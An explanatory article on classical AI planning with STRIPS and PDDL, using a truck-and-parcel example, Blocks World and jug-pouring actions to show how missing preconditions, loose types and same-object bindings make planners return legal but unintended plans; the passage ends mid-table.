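# Modeling errors that lead classical planners to unintended plans

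## What a classical planner is given and what it guarantees

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A classical planner is a program for the simplest form of this problem. It takes a description, usually written by hand, of objects, the available actions and what each action changes, and it outputs a plan. The planner has no information about the world beyond this description, so a plan can include anything the description wrongly permits. For example, a truck might deliver a parcel to one town while standing in another if the description doesn't require the truck to be in the town where it delivers. An *unintended plan* satisfies the description, but the description's author would reject it because nobody could carry it out or because it does something unwanted.

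The unintended plans discussed here come from errors in the description given to the planner, which may itself be working perfectly. To see why, one needs to be fairly exact about what a planner is given and what its designers guarantee about the plans it returns.

*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) lists the simplifying assumptions that make planning "classical". The world has finitely many states, the planner starts with complete information, every action has exactly one outcome, nothing changes unless a planned action changes it, and time does not appear explicitly. Other kinds of planning drop one or more of these assumptions.

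### Facts, actions and states

The usual format goes back to STRIPS (the STanford Research Institute Problem Solver), a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote around 1970 for a robot called Shakey. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes each action by a precondition, a list of statements to add and a list of statements to delete. In 1998 a competition committee turned this style into a common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so that different planners could run on the same problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), who wrote its manual, *PDDL*, intended the language to express only the "physics" of a domain, with no advice about which actions suit which goals. An author using the basic language cannot mark a plan as silly, so the physics has to rule it out or the costs have to make it unattractive.

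A *fact* is a predicate applied to objects, such as at(t, A), for "t is at A". A *state* is the set of facts that are true at some moment. The types of object, the predicates and the actions together make up the *domain model*, and a *planning task* adds to it the objects themselves, an initial state, a goal (a set of facts that must all be true at the end) and sometimes costs. Each action *a* has a precondition Pre(*a*), the facts that must hold for the action to be applicable, along with add effects Add(*a*), which it makes true, and delete effects Del(*a*), which it makes false. If Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, applying the action in state *s* produces the state

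*s*′ = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*).

Applying an action removes the facts on its delete list and then adds the facts on its add list, so a fact on both lists ends up true. Fox and Long (2003) fixed this order in their formal semantics for PDDL2.1. Aiello and Georgievski put the adds first, so the same fact ends up false. The two formulas give different results only when an action has a fact on both lists, as in a drive from A to A. The truck stays at A under Fox and Long's order but has no location under the other.

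A *legal plan* is a sequence of actions in which the first is applicable in the initial state, each later one is applicable in the state the previous action produced, and the final state contains every goal fact. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. If the author gives no costs, each action usually counts as 1, so the plan's cost is its length. An *optimal plan* is a legal plan such that no other legal plan has a lower cost.

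### A delivery task

An example planning problem has a truck t, two parcels p1 and p2, and three towns A, B and C, with two-way roads A–B and B–C. The truck and p2 start at A, and p1 starts at C. The parcels should change places, so the goal is p1 at A and p2 at C. The domain model has three actions, in which *p* is any parcel and *x* and *y* are any towns.

| Action | Precondition | Delete effect | Add effect |
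|---|---|---|---|
| drive(t, *x*, *y*) | t at *x*; road from *x* to *y* | t at *x* | t at *y* |
| load(*p*, t, *x*) | t at *x*; *p* at *x* | *p* at *x* | *p* in t |
| unload(*p*, t, *x*) | t at *x*; *p* in t | *p* in t | *p* at *x* |

In PDDL, where question marks introduce variables and "not" introduces a delete effect, the first of these reads:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - location)
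  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

This belongs in the *domain file*, with the other two actions and the declarations of types and predicates. The particulars of one job go into a *problem file*, and an author can pair the same domain file with any number of these:

```
(define (problem swap-parcels)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects t - truck  p1 p2 - parcel  A B C - location)
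  (:init (at t A) (at p1 C) (at p2 A)
         (road A B) (road B A) (road B C) (road C B))
  (:goal (and (at p1 A) (at p2 C))))
```

To assign costs to actions, an author adds an effect such as (increase (total-cost) 3) to each action, sets the total cost to zero in the initial state, and specifies in the problem file that the planner should minimize the total.

Before searching, many planners *ground* the model by replacing the variables in each action with every combination of objects of the right types. Here, this gives 9 drives, 6 loads and 6 unloads. The number of instances grows quickly with the number of objects. Aiello and Georgievski count 45 million instances of a single load action for 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations.

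The shortest correct plan has 8 actions.

| Step | Action | Truck | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | A | C | A |
| 1 | load p2 at A | A | C | in t |
| 2 | drive A to B | B | C | in t |
| 3 | drive B to C | C | C | in t |
| 4 | unload p2 at C | C | C | C |
| 5 | load p1 at C | C | in t | C |
| 6 | drive C to B | B | in t | C |
| 7 | drive B to A | A | in t | C |
| 8 | unload p1 at A | A | A | C |

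No shorter plan exists. Only loading and unloading change a parcel's location, and each parcel has to end up in a different town from where it starts, so the two parcels need at least four of these actions. The truck also needs at least four drives, two to reach p1 in C and two to bring it back to A. Swapping steps 4 and 5 gives the only other plan of the same length, which works because the model doesn't limit how much the truck can hold.

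### What the author leaves out

The problem file above lists seven facts. With these types and predicates one can form twenty, among them at(p1, B), in(p2, t) and road(A, C). The other thirteen are false because the file omits them. Ghallab and colleagues specify that in PDDL any fact absent from the initial state counts as false unless the domain model explicitly requests a different treatment. This rule, the *closed-world assumption*, is why each two-way road needs two entries. PDDL has no built-in rule that roads run both ways, and Fox and Long point out that an author must write out every instance of a symmetric relation.

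Their own paper accidentally demonstrates this with a typo that makes its example problem unsolvable. A truck in Rome has to reach Paris with enough fuel for one more drive, and the initial state is supposed to include a direct connection. The printed line misspells the predicate "accessible" as "acessible", so the correctly spelled fact is missing from the initial state and therefore false. The only remaining route runs through Berlin and takes two drives. A syntax checker would catch the misspelling, because no predicate has that name, but it would not catch the omission of the whole line.

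The closed-world assumption covers only the predicates and objects in the model. *Classical Planning Problems and PDDL (2019)*, a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, describes the required information as "complete relative to the model". The modeler must supply everything about those predicates and objects, but need not supply anything about the rest of the world. The delivery task, for example, has no predicate for landslides. If a landslide closes the road from B to C, the file still lists the road, so the truck can still drive along it in the model.

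A second convention is that a fact keeps its value when an action happens unless the action's description mentions it. The description of driving from A to B does not mention p1, so p1 stays where it was. In an earlier system by Cordell Green, actions were statements of logic. Logic alone does not imply that boxes stay put when a robot moves, so the author had to add an axiom for every relation that an action left unchanged. The difficulty of stating all these non-changes concisely is the *frame problem*. Fikes and Nilsson avoided it by listing only the relations that an action affects and assuming that the rest stay the same. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) calls this the "STRIPS assumption" and describes it as the product of frustration and a practical wish for an effective planner. It is also called the *frame assumption*.

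The drawback is that the author has to think of every change. Ghallab and colleagues illustrate PDDL with a briefcase that someone carries between home and office. Their action for moving it needs a clause saying that everything inside the briefcase moves too. Without that clause, the briefcase would arrive at the office while its contents stayed at home. The delivery model avoids this problem by deleting a parcel's location when it is loaded, so the parcel has no location that could become out of date when the truck moves.

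Under both conventions, an omission has a definite meaning. The model has no value for "unknown" and no way to mark whether the author left a fact out deliberately or never thought of it. The planner also cannot infer missing facts from the names of predicates. The guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* explains that predicates other than equality have no intrinsic meaning; the meaning of "at" depends entirely on which facts the initial state lists and on what the actions do to them. The delivery task has 11 facts that can change, which makes 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 combinations. Only 48 of them describe a possible arrangement, with the truck in one of three towns and each parcel in one of three towns or in the truck. No line of the model excludes the other 2,000. The planner stays within the 48 because the initial state is one of them and all three actions, as written above,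 lead from one of them to another.

### What the guarantees cover

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is legal. It is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it finds a legal plan whenever one exists. It is *optimal* if every plan it returns is optimal. These guarantees are realistic in classical planning. Aiello and Georgievski note that the number of states is finite, so an algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists and whether one with at most *k* actions exists. This may take very long because both problems are PSPACE-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with input size.

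All of these definitions rest on the word "legal", and legality is a relation between a plan and a planning task. The world does not come into it. If someone puts a false statement into the model, every promise still holds: the planner returns only plans that the flawed model allows, and finds one if the flawed model has one. A separate program that checks finished plans against the same model is no help either, because an unintended plan passes the check. (Even the promise about the model needs a small discount. According to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, many planners have eccentricities and may interpret some constructs incorrectly.)

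A proof that a plan will work in the world must assume that the model is accurate, which is the part in doubt. Fikes and Nilsson later admitted that their account of their convention was vague and flawed, and Vladimir Lifschitz supplied a precise semantics for STRIPS in the 1980s. The first premise of *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a machine-checked version of his soundness theorem, is that the set of action descriptions is a "sound system". Roughly, this means that the initial description is true, that each action is possible whenever its precondition holds, and that each action has its listed effects and changes nothing else that the model treats as unchanged. If the premise holds, a plan that works in the model also works in the world. But no planner can check the premise, because it is a claim about the actual trucks and roads.

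From the outset, Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an operator, which the program applies to a model while planning, from the associated routine, which makes the robot move. The distinction matters little in chess or a puzzle, where the rules fully define what each move does, but it mattered immediately with Shakey. Fikes and Nilsson recall that the state after the robot carried out a plan often differed from the state the planner had computed, and they name inadequacies in the world model, the robot's effectors, or both as possible causes. Their remedy was an execution monitor, which checked after each step whether the facts that the rest of the plan relied on were true. The monitor is a good way to detect that a plan is failing, but it would not catch a plan that goes exactly as modeled while doing damage the model has no predicate for.

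Many planners do not guarantee an optimal plan. A *satisficing* planner returns any legal plan it finds, usually because proving that no better one exists would take too long. According to the same PDDL guide, many planners do not try to optimize at all. On the delivery task, such a planner might drive to C empty, bring p1 back to A, and then load p2 and take it to C. This plan takes 10 actions instead of 8, but it is legal, and the extra actions are not evidence of an error in the model.

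The difference between optimal and satisficing planners matters more when the model contains an error. If some unintended plan has a lower total action cost than every correct one, an optimal planner will return an unintended plan. A satisficing planner might also return one, or it might find a correct plan first and stop, depending on its search order. A sensible plan from a satisficing planner is therefore rather weak evidence that the model is sound.

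## Errors that add plans and errors that remove them

An optimal planner returns the best legal plan, so an error in the model affects the result only by changing which plans are legal. A *permissive error* adds plans that should not be legal, and a *restrictive error* removes plans that should be. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) calls a plan negative if it is legal in the flawed model but fails in the world, and positive if it works in the world but may be illegal in the flawed model.

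Authors usually find restrictive errors sooner. A restrictive error often leaves the task with no plan, or with a plan that makes an odd detour, and either result prompts the author to check the model. A permissive error yields a plan that reaches the goal and passes a validator. The plan may also be shorter than the author expected, which is easy to mistake for an improvement. Research on model repair also tends to focus on restrictive errors. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) lists making an unsolvable task solvable among the field's most prominent aims. A program can establish that a task has no plan, but judging whether a plan is absurd takes someone who knows what the model describes.

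### Which edits can only remove plans

*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) looks at how to edit a model's actions so that no plan can reach a forbidden state. If the only edits are adding preconditions, removing add effects and adding delete effects, every legal plan of the edited task is also a legal plan of the original.

To prove this, run the same plan in both tasks side by side. Let *r* be the current state in the restricted task and *s* the current state in the original. At every step *r* ⊆ *s*, meaning that whatever is true in the restricted task is also true in the original. This holds at the start because the two initial states are the same. Suppose it holds at some later point, and the next action is *a*′ in the restricted task and *a* in the original. Since *a*′ is applicable in *r*,

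Pre(*a*) ⊆ Pre(*a*′) ⊆ *r* ⊆ *s*,

so *a* is applicable in *s*. The restricted version deletes at least as much and adds at most as much, which gives

(*r* \ Del(*a*′)) ∪ Add(*a*′) ⊆ (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*),

so the relation still holds after the action. At the end of the plan, every goal fact is true in *r* and therefore also in *s*.

The inclusion covers all legal plans, including those that revisit states. Pozanco and colleagues state the result in terms of the number of plans that never visit a state twice, and that version can fail. Suppose one action achieves the goal and another does nothing. The only plan that doesn't repeat a state is the useful action by itself. If the idle action is changed so that it deletes some irrelevant fact, it can come before or after the useful action without repeating a state, which makes three such plans. All three were legal before the change, so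 the inclusion still holds. The inclusion is also enough for Pozanco and colleagues' purpose, because it means that a task without plans still has none after these edits.

A modeler can usefully reverse this comparison by treating the restricted task as the correct model and the original as the file the author wrote. The author has then omitted a precondition or a delete effect, or has written a surplus add effect. Every correct plan is still legal, but other plans may be legal too. If the action costs are right, the optimal cost stays the same or falls, because the planner minimizes over all the correct plans and any extra ones.

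The proof never needed the two initial states to be equal. It is enough that the first *r* is contained in the first *s*, and that the original task's goal facts are among those of the restricted task. The result therefore extends to the problem file:

| Part of the model | Can only add plans | Can only remove plans |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | omitted | surplus |
| Add effect | surplus | omitted |
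| Delete effect | omitted | surplus |
| Initial fact | surplus | omitted |
| Goal fact | omitted | surplus |

Lin and colleagues randomly applied the kinds of edits in the first three rows to damage benchmark domains, and described the two groups of edits as overly relaxing and overly restricting the domain. The delivery task illustrates the fourth row. Adding a surplus line, (road A C), lets the truck drive straight to C and shortens the best plan from 8 actions to 7. If the author instead omits (road C B), the truck can never leave C, so p1 never reaches A and the task has no plan.

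### Negative preconditions

The result assumes that preconditions and goals ask only for facts to be true. PDDL also has *negative preconditions*, which require a fact to be false, and with them the table is no longer reliable. Two actions are enough to break it:

| Action | Precondition | Delete effect | Add effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | road blocked | road blocked | none |
| deliver | road not blocked | none | parcel delivered |

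The road is blocked at the start, and the goal is a delivered parcel. The plan is to clear the road and then deliver the parcel. If the author forgets the delete effect of "clear", the road stays blocked and "deliver" never becomes applicable. The omission removes every plan, although according to the table an omitted delete effect can only add plans.

The proof fails at the step from *r* to *s*. With positive preconditions, extra true facts never prevent an action, but here the flawed model has one extra true fact, "road blocked", which prevents the delivery. Surplus add effects and surplus initial facts can cause the same failure. Conditional effects, which apply only when some further condition holds, can also invalidate the result, because an extra true fact may trigger a deletion.

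The first row of the table still holds. An additional precondition, positive or negative, doesn't change the action's effects, so it can only make the action inapplicable in some states. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026) rely on this in *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*. They allow negative preconditions and look for edits that make a correct but rejected plan legal. They consider adding delete effects, but not adding preconditions, because adding a precondition could never help.

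An author can make the table apply again by replacing "road not blocked" with a positive fact, "road open", which the "clear" action adds. Then, as in the table, forgetting to delete "road blocked" doesn't affect the delivery, but forgetting to add "road open" makes it impossible.

A careless repair of a restrictive error can easily introduce a permissive one. *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that takes an unsolvable task and looks for missing effects, including delete effects, that would make it solvable. The researchers penalize delete effects more heavily because they think that if an action requires a path not to be blocked, it is usually better to search for another path than to have the repair delete the obstacle.

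### The truck that cannot reach Paris

The misspelled road from Rome to Paris in Fox and Long's vehicle example is a restrictive error, and its visible result depends heavily on the rest of the task. The initial state defines three fuel levels, in the order full, half and empty. Each drive lowers the vehicle's fuel by one level, so an empty vehicle cannot drive.

The truck starts with half a tank, so without the direct road it can get no further than Berlin. The goal also requires a car to get from Paris to Rome, which it can do in two drives on its full tank. The planner still returns no plan, since a plan has to achieve the whole goal, and the author can't tell from the failure alone that the truck is the problem.

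If the truck had started with a full tank, the same typo would have been much harder to notice. The truck would have gone through Berlin, making four drives instead of three, and only someone who knew about the direct road would have seen anything wrong.

This also means that an author can make the failure go away without finding its cause. Filling the truck's tank produces the four-drive plan, but the road is still missing. A worse fix is to delete the precondition of "drive" that links the fuel level before a drive to the level after it. This makes the task solvable again, but the planner may then pick any fuel level for the arrival, so the truck can leave Rome half full and reach Berlin with a full tank.

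A strict parser would catch the typo "acessible" because it checks each name in the problem file against the declarations in the domain file. A lenient parser would store the line as one more fact, but no action mentions that predicate, so the fact would have no effect and the road would still be missing from the model.

Lenient parsing occurs in practice. In an issue-tracker thread with messages from 2014, a contributor offered a patch for Fast Downward, a widely used planner, to check the predicates and arguments in the initial state, which suggests that the planner lacked such a check at the time. Dedicated checkers also miss errors. A course page from Linköping University recommends the parser that comes with VAL, a plan validation system, but warns that it misses some errors, such as a missing space between a dash and a type name. *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes* (Sleath and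 Bercher, 2023) lists potential modeling errors and compares which ones different tools detect. According to a reader's online notes on the paper, Sleath and Bercher published 56 flawed domains, and no tool found every error.

If a lenient parser accepts a misspelling, the consequences depend on where it is. A misspelled precondition usually requires a fact that is never true, so the action is never applicable. A misspelled add effect never adds the fact that later actions need. Both errors are restrictive, and the author will probably notice a failure. A misspelled delete effect removes a fact that was never true, so the intended fact stays true. In a model with only positive preconditions, this error is permissive, and the planner still returns plans.

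Even a strict parser can't detect a well-formed line that is false. If the author types (road A C) instead of (road A B), the parser accepts it because every name is valid.

### Why known good plans are a one-sided test

A natural way to test a model is to collect plans that should work and check that the model accepts them. The monotonicity result implies that, with positive preconditions and goals, this test can't detect an error that only adds plans, because every correct plan is still legal.

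Lin and colleagues ran into this problem with two domains that they damaged by hand. In Blocks World, a standard test domain in which a robot arm stacks blocks, they removed the requirement that a block be clear (have nothing on top of it) from three actions. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, they removed the requirement that a gripper be free before it picks up a ball, and the add effect that makes the gripper free again when it drops one. An earlier repair method, which takes only known good plans as input, proposed no repairs for either domain because every good plan was already legal. When Lin and colleagues also supplied plans that should fail, and marked the action at which each should fail, their extended method recovered all the errors they had introduced.

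Bad plans are therefore useful as test cases, but somebody has to come up with them. In robotics, a failed execution or simulation can supply one. An author working only with the file has to imagine what the planner might do.

### Dormant errors

A *dormant error* does not change the best plan for the current task. The surplus road from A to C shortens the parcel swap, but it would be dormant if the only goal were to take p2 to B, because the best plan would still be to load, drive and unload. Dormant errors cause more trouble in a domain file than in a problem file, because people reuse the domain file with new problems.

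In an example from a bartending domain, Gragera and colleagues suppose that the action for cleaning a used shot glass is missing the add effect that makes the glass clean. The omission makes no difference until a task requires using the same glass twice, and then the planner finds no plan. Declaring the glass clean in the initial state doesn't solve the problem, because the glass gets dirty again.

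A dormant error can also be permissive and restrictive at once. Suppose the author of the delivery model swaps two variables, so that driving from *x* to *y* requires a road from *y* to *x*. If every road in the task runs both ways, the flawed model has the same plans as the correct one. But on a map with a one-way street, the truck can use that street only in the forbidden direction.

A correct plan is therefore limited evidence about the model that produced it. The 8-action plan for the parcel swap uses 8 of the 21 grounded actions and shows that the model permits this plan. If an optimal planner returned it, it also shows that no unintended plan for this task costs less than 8. It doesn't rule out an unintended plan that costs 9 here and would have the lowest cost on another map. On an older scale used by Bercher and colleagues, one good plan is enough to call a model "runnable", which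 means it solves at least some problems in its domain, but not "proven", which means it meets the requirements of the application.

Whether to worry about errors that no current task exposes depends partly on what the model is for. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (2018) argues that a verifier should ignore a bad action sequence if it doesn't achieve the goal, because a planner would never return it. This is reasonable for a model with one fixed goal, and it avoids many false alarms. But the result holds only for that goal, so anyone who changes the goal has to verify the model again.

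Correcting one error can also expose another. In the damaged Gripper domain, the missing add effect does no harm at first because no action requires a free gripper. If the author restores the missing precondition, each gripper can pick up one ball but never counts as free again. A robot with two grippers can then move only two balls in total, so tasks that require moving more no longer have plans.

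## Types and parameters that admit the wrong objects

In the delivery model, "?t - truck" in the parameter list of "drive" allows only trucks to fill that place. A type therefore works like an extra precondition, except that no action can change whether it holds. Without the type, any object in the task can fill the place. By the monotonicity result, this omission can only add plans, so testing the model against known good plans will not reveal it. A variable's name does not restrict what it accepts, so an untyped parameter called "?truck" can be filled by a parcel.

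### Parcels that drive themselves

Suppose the author writes "drive" without types:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

Trucks and parcels share the predicate "at", so a parcel in a town also meets this precondition. The best plan for the swap now has 4 actions instead of 8. Parcel p1 drives from C to B and on to A, p2 drives from A to B and on to C, and the truck stays where it is.

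Each of the three parameters can now take any of the six objects, so "drive" has 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 groundings instead of 9. Most are never applicable, because a town is never "at" anything. The number that are applicable in some reachable state rises from 4 to 12, because three objects can now travel along each of the four road entries.

The consequences depend on which action lacks types. In each row below, the other two actions keep theirs.

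| Untyped action | Groundings, typed and untyped | Usable, typed and untyped | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive | 9 and 216 | 4 and 12 | 4 |
| load | 6 and 216 | 6 and 27 | 8 |
| unload | 6 and 216 | 6 and 6 | 8 |

If only "load" is untyped, the planner can put one parcel inside another, or the truck inside itself. The error stays dormant because these extra actions don't shorten the swap, since only the truck can drive and "unload" still takes only parcels out of trucks. If only "unload" is untyped, it gains no usable instances, because "load" still has its types and is the only action that puts one object inside another.

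*The Automatic Inference of State Invariants in TIM* (Fox and Long, 2011) uses two vehicles to show that omitting types is harmless in some actions but not in others. The action for driving a rocket requires the rocket to have fuel. Nothing else in the task ever has fuel, so omitting the types only adds action instances that never become applicable. The action for flying an aircraft requires only that the aircraft be at a location, so without types it lets packages fly. The fuel requirement excludes packages rather accidentally, and if a modeler later removes fuel to simplify the model, packages can drive too.

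Checking the states a plan passes through doesn't reveal that parcels are driving themselves. The untyped "drive" moves an object from one town to another and deletes its old location, so every state is one of the 48 possible arrangements of truck and parcels. The error is only in the transitions between states, where a parcel changes towns without the truck carrying it.

### Types that are too broad or in the wrong place

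Since "at" applies to both trucks and parcels, an author will often declare a common supertype for them, such as "locatable". The author can then easily write "?t - locatable" in "drive" as well. The planner finds the same 4-action plan, and a type checker reports no error because "at" takes an argument of type "locatable".

The mistake can also be in the type hierarchy. If the modeler declares parcels as a subtype of trucks, the planner can apply "drive" to a parcel, even though the action's parameter is correctly typed as a truck. A reviewer who reads only the actions will miss the error.

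The problem file can produce this error too, through the missing space that VAL's parser overlooks:

```
(:objects p1 p2 -parcel
          t - truck
          A B C - location)
```

If a problem file declares `p1 p2 -parcel t - truck`, with no space after the first hyphen, the parcels p1 and p2 can become trucks. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting* explains that under the standard reading, "-parcel" is the name of another object, and every name before the next free-standing hyphen gets the type after it. All four names are then trucks, so a plan can drive the parcels even if the domain file is correct. Some planners instead split "-parcel" into a hyphen and a type, so two planners can return plans of 4 and 8 actions for the same files.

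A type that is too narrow is a restrictive error. If the drive action accepts only trucks and an author adds vans as a separate type, instead of putting both under a shared vehicle type, no van can drive. When the task has enough trucks, the only symptom is that the vans never move.

Modelers can check for faulty types by listing the grounded actions before planning. The VAL package has a tool for this, which Linköping University recommends. In its sample output for an untyped version of the Wumpus World, a puzzle in which an agent hunts for gold near a monster, the tool lists the same move between two squares for ten objects: the agent, the monster, an arrow, the gold and six squares. A listed action may still never be applicable, so the modeler has to check suspicious ones against their preconditions.

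### One object in two roles

Types cannot help when two parameters properly have the same type and the planner fills both with the same object. In the paper that introduced PDDL2.1, Fox and Long print an action that pours all the water from one jug into another:

| Parameters | Precondition | Effects, in the printed order |
|---|---|---|
| two jugs, *j* and *k* | free space in *k* ≥ amount in *j* | set the amount in *j* to 0 ("assign"); raise the amount in *k* by the amount in *j* ("increase") |

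No condition requires *j* and *k* to be different jugs. If a jug with capacity 10 holds 4 units and is poured into itself, its free space is 6, which is at least 4, so the precondition holds. The effects then both set the jug's amount to 0 and increase it by 4.

Fox and Long's formal semantics rules out this pour even though its precondition holds. A grounded action is invalid if it changes the same number through two different types of update, such as "assign" and "increase". The result of executing an invalid action is undefined, so no legal plan can contain one.

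A program that skips this validity check has to compute some number, and the number depends on how it handles the updates.

| How the program applies the two effects | Amount afterwards |
|---|---|
| In the printed order, each reading the current amount | 0, then 0 + 0 = 0 |
| In the printed order, with the increase fixed at the old amount | 0, then 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Both new values computed from the old amount, the second overwriting the first | 0, then 4 + 4 = 8 |

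So the water vanishes, stays the same or doubles. If it doubles, a jug with one unit could reach 8 units in three pours, and a planner could use this to create water that a plan requires. The first procedure departs from the definitions in another way, because they specify that the right-hand side of an update uses the amounts from before the action.

An older version of the action, by Drew McDermott, also allows a jug to be poured into itself. It sets the amount in the first jug to 0 and the amount in the second to the sum of the two, so pouring a jug that holds 4 into itself assigns both 0 and 8 to the same variable. This is also invalid under the later definitions.

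### When an add effect beats a delete effect

PDDL2.1 applies deletions of facts before additions, which makes many cases where two parameters take the same object harmless, as with the drive from A to A. This rule does not apply to numeric effects.

In Blocks World, the rule helps in some cases and fails in others. The following action moves a block *b* from *x* to *y*. Fox and Long's TIM paper quotes it from a 1980 textbook by Bundy and colleagues.

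| Precondition | Delete effect | Add effect |
|---|---|---|
| *b* on *x*; *b* clear; *y* clear | *b* on *x*; *y* clear | *b* on *y*; *x* clear; table clear |

A textbook case is moving block B from C to C. The action deletes "B on C" and "C clear" but also adds both, so they end up true. In a proper state, the requirement that the destination be clear rules out this move, because C cannot be clear while B is on it, but that precondition is there for another purpose. If the model omits it, the move becomes applicable, and afterwards C counts as clear with B still on top of it. The planner can then take C out from under B.

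The table is always clear in this model, so moving B from the table to the table is legal even with every precondition in place. The move changes nothing if the planner applies deletions before additions. A planner that applied deletions last would leave B on nothing, and no later action could move it, because every move requires the block to be on something.

Moving B onto itself is worse. Suppose B is on C, and the goal is to put C on a clear block D. The correct plan moves B to the table and then C to D. Moving B from C onto B also satisfies the preconditions, since B is clear. It deletes "B on C" and "B clear", and it adds "B on B" and "C clear". None of the deleted facts is added back, so the rule about adds and deletes doesn't apply. C can then move to D. This plan also has two actions, so even an optimal planner may return it, and B can never move again because B itself is on top of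 it.

### What the remedies cost and miss

Narrowing a parameter's type is the easiest way to exclude the wrong kind of object. Typing all three parameters of "drive" takes a few words and reduces the 216 groundings to 9 before the search starts. Typing only the truck would leave 36. Narrower types don't fix the jug error, because both parameters have to be jugs. They also require a planner that supports types.

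A static predicate, one that no action changes, can replace a type. The author adds (truck ?t) to the precondition of "drive" and the fact (truck t) to the problem file. This works in planners that don't support types, but every problem file must list these facts. If the author omits the fact for a new truck, the closed-world assumption makes it false and that truck cannot drive. The planner may still generate all 216 groundings unless it checks static facts while grounding.

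An explicit inequality, written (not (= ?j ?k)) for the two jugs, stops both parameters from binding to the same object but doesn't exclude objects of the wrong type. It compares only the parameters, not facts that change, so it doesn't invalidate the monotonicity result as other negative preconditions can. Each pair of parameters that must differ needs its own inequality, so the Blocks World action needs two, one for *b* and *y* and one for *x* and *y*. According to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, many planners that support equality accept its negation even if they allow no other negation.

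Sometimes an existing static relation already prevents two parameters from taking the same object. The delivery model needs no inequality in "drive" because no town has a road to itself. It would need one if a script generated the road list from every pair of towns, including each town paired with itself.

Some planners automatically forbid binding two parameters of an action to the same object. Linköping University's *Planning Domains and Problem Instances in PDDL* explains that this avoids pointless actions, such as moving a robot from a location to the same location. An author who tests the jug model only on such a planner will never see a jug poured into itself, and the error appears when someone else runs the file on a planner that allows it.

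The ban on using the same object for two parameters can also remove plans the author wants. The PDDL guide describes a chess-like action that moves a piece to a column and a row, with the letters A to H standing for both. Under the ban, no piece can move to the eight squares whose column and row have the same letter, so some problems have no solution. Giving the columns and rows separate names avoids this, since every square then combines two different objects.

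Binding two parameters to the same object occasionally causes an error message. If a cost function has no entry for flying from the depot to the depot, a planner may stop with the error "could not find instantiation for PNE", where PNE stands for primitive numeric expression. Linköping University gives this as a likely cause of the error. Adding the missing cost removes the error but leaves the pointless flight in the model.

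### Inferring types from the actions

TIM, Fox and Long's Type Inference Module, infers types from the actions and the initial state. For each parameter of each action, it records which properties the object filling that parameter loses and gains. Loading, for example, makes an object exchange being at a place for being inside something. TIM groups the properties that an object can exchange for one another, and separates out those it can gain without losing any, such as having something inside it. Objects that belong to the same groups form a type.

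In one example, a task has a rocket, a package, London and Paris, and the action "load" requires only that two things be in the same place. TIM correctly separates the rocket, the package and the cities into three types, but it also lists the package as an object that can have things inside it. The author can see from this that "load" is missing a restriction.

TIM infers only restrictions that the description already implies, so it doesn't repair the model. If the actions allow packages to fly, packages can still fly after TIM has run. TIM gives the modeler a list of the types that can fill each parameter, but someone has to read the list and notice that it includes packages under "fly".

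The inferred types greatly reduce the planner's work. For a rocket task with *p* packages, Fox and Long report that their planner STAN builds 4(*p* + 1) action instances with TIM and (*p* + 3)<sup>2</sup>(*p* + 5) + 2*p* without it. With ten packages, STAN builds 44 instances instead of 2,555.

Fox and Long also report that TIM exposed flaws in some published benchmark domains, but don't name them. Their printed output for Logistics, a benchmark in which trucks and airplanes carry packages between cities, shows that the action "unload" accepts trucks and airplanes as cargo. This is as harmless as the untyped "unload" in the delivery model, because the two loading actions accept only packages. For another benchmark, about changing a tire, the output suggests that almost any object could be on a wheel hub. Fox and Long blame this on TIM's own types being too coarse, so a surprising entry in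 TIM's output may not be an error in the model.

TIM also does little to help detect a block that sits on itself, because it cannot infer that "on" never relates an object to itself. DISCOPLAN, a similar program by Gerevini and Schubert, can infer rules of this kind. If a program like DISCOPLAN fails to derive this rule for a Blocks World model, the modeler should check whether an inequality is missing.

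## Missing preconditions

A type limits which objects an action can take, and the other preconditions limit when it can take them. In the delivery model, "load" requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same town. If the author requires the parcel to be in town *x* but forgets to require the same of the truck, the shortest plan for the parcel swap falls from 8 actions to 6.

| Step | Action | Truck | Depends on the error |
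|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load p1 at C | A | yes |
| 2 | unload p1 at A | A | no |
| 3 | load p2 at A | A | no |
| 4 | drive A to B | B | no |
| 5 | drive B to C | C | no |
| 6 | unload p2 at C | C | no |

In step 1, the truck is at A and loads a parcel that is two drives away. The rest of the plan is ordinary. The truck still has to visit C because "unload" still has its location precondition. If "unload" lacks that precondition too, the plan has 4 actions and the truck never moves.

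| Step | Action | Truck | Depends on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | load p1 at C | A | yes, in "load" |
| 2 | unload p1 at A | A | no |
| 3 | load p2 at A | A | no |
| 4 | unload p2 at C | A | yes, in "unload" |

The three actions have six preconditions between them, and the planner gains from the loss of any one.

| Omitted precondition | Shortest plan | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|
| drive: truck at *x* | 5 | "drives from B to C" while in A, and is then in both A and C |
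| drive: road from *x* to *y* | 6 | drives straight between A and C |
| load: truck at *x* | 6 | loads p1 from two towns away |
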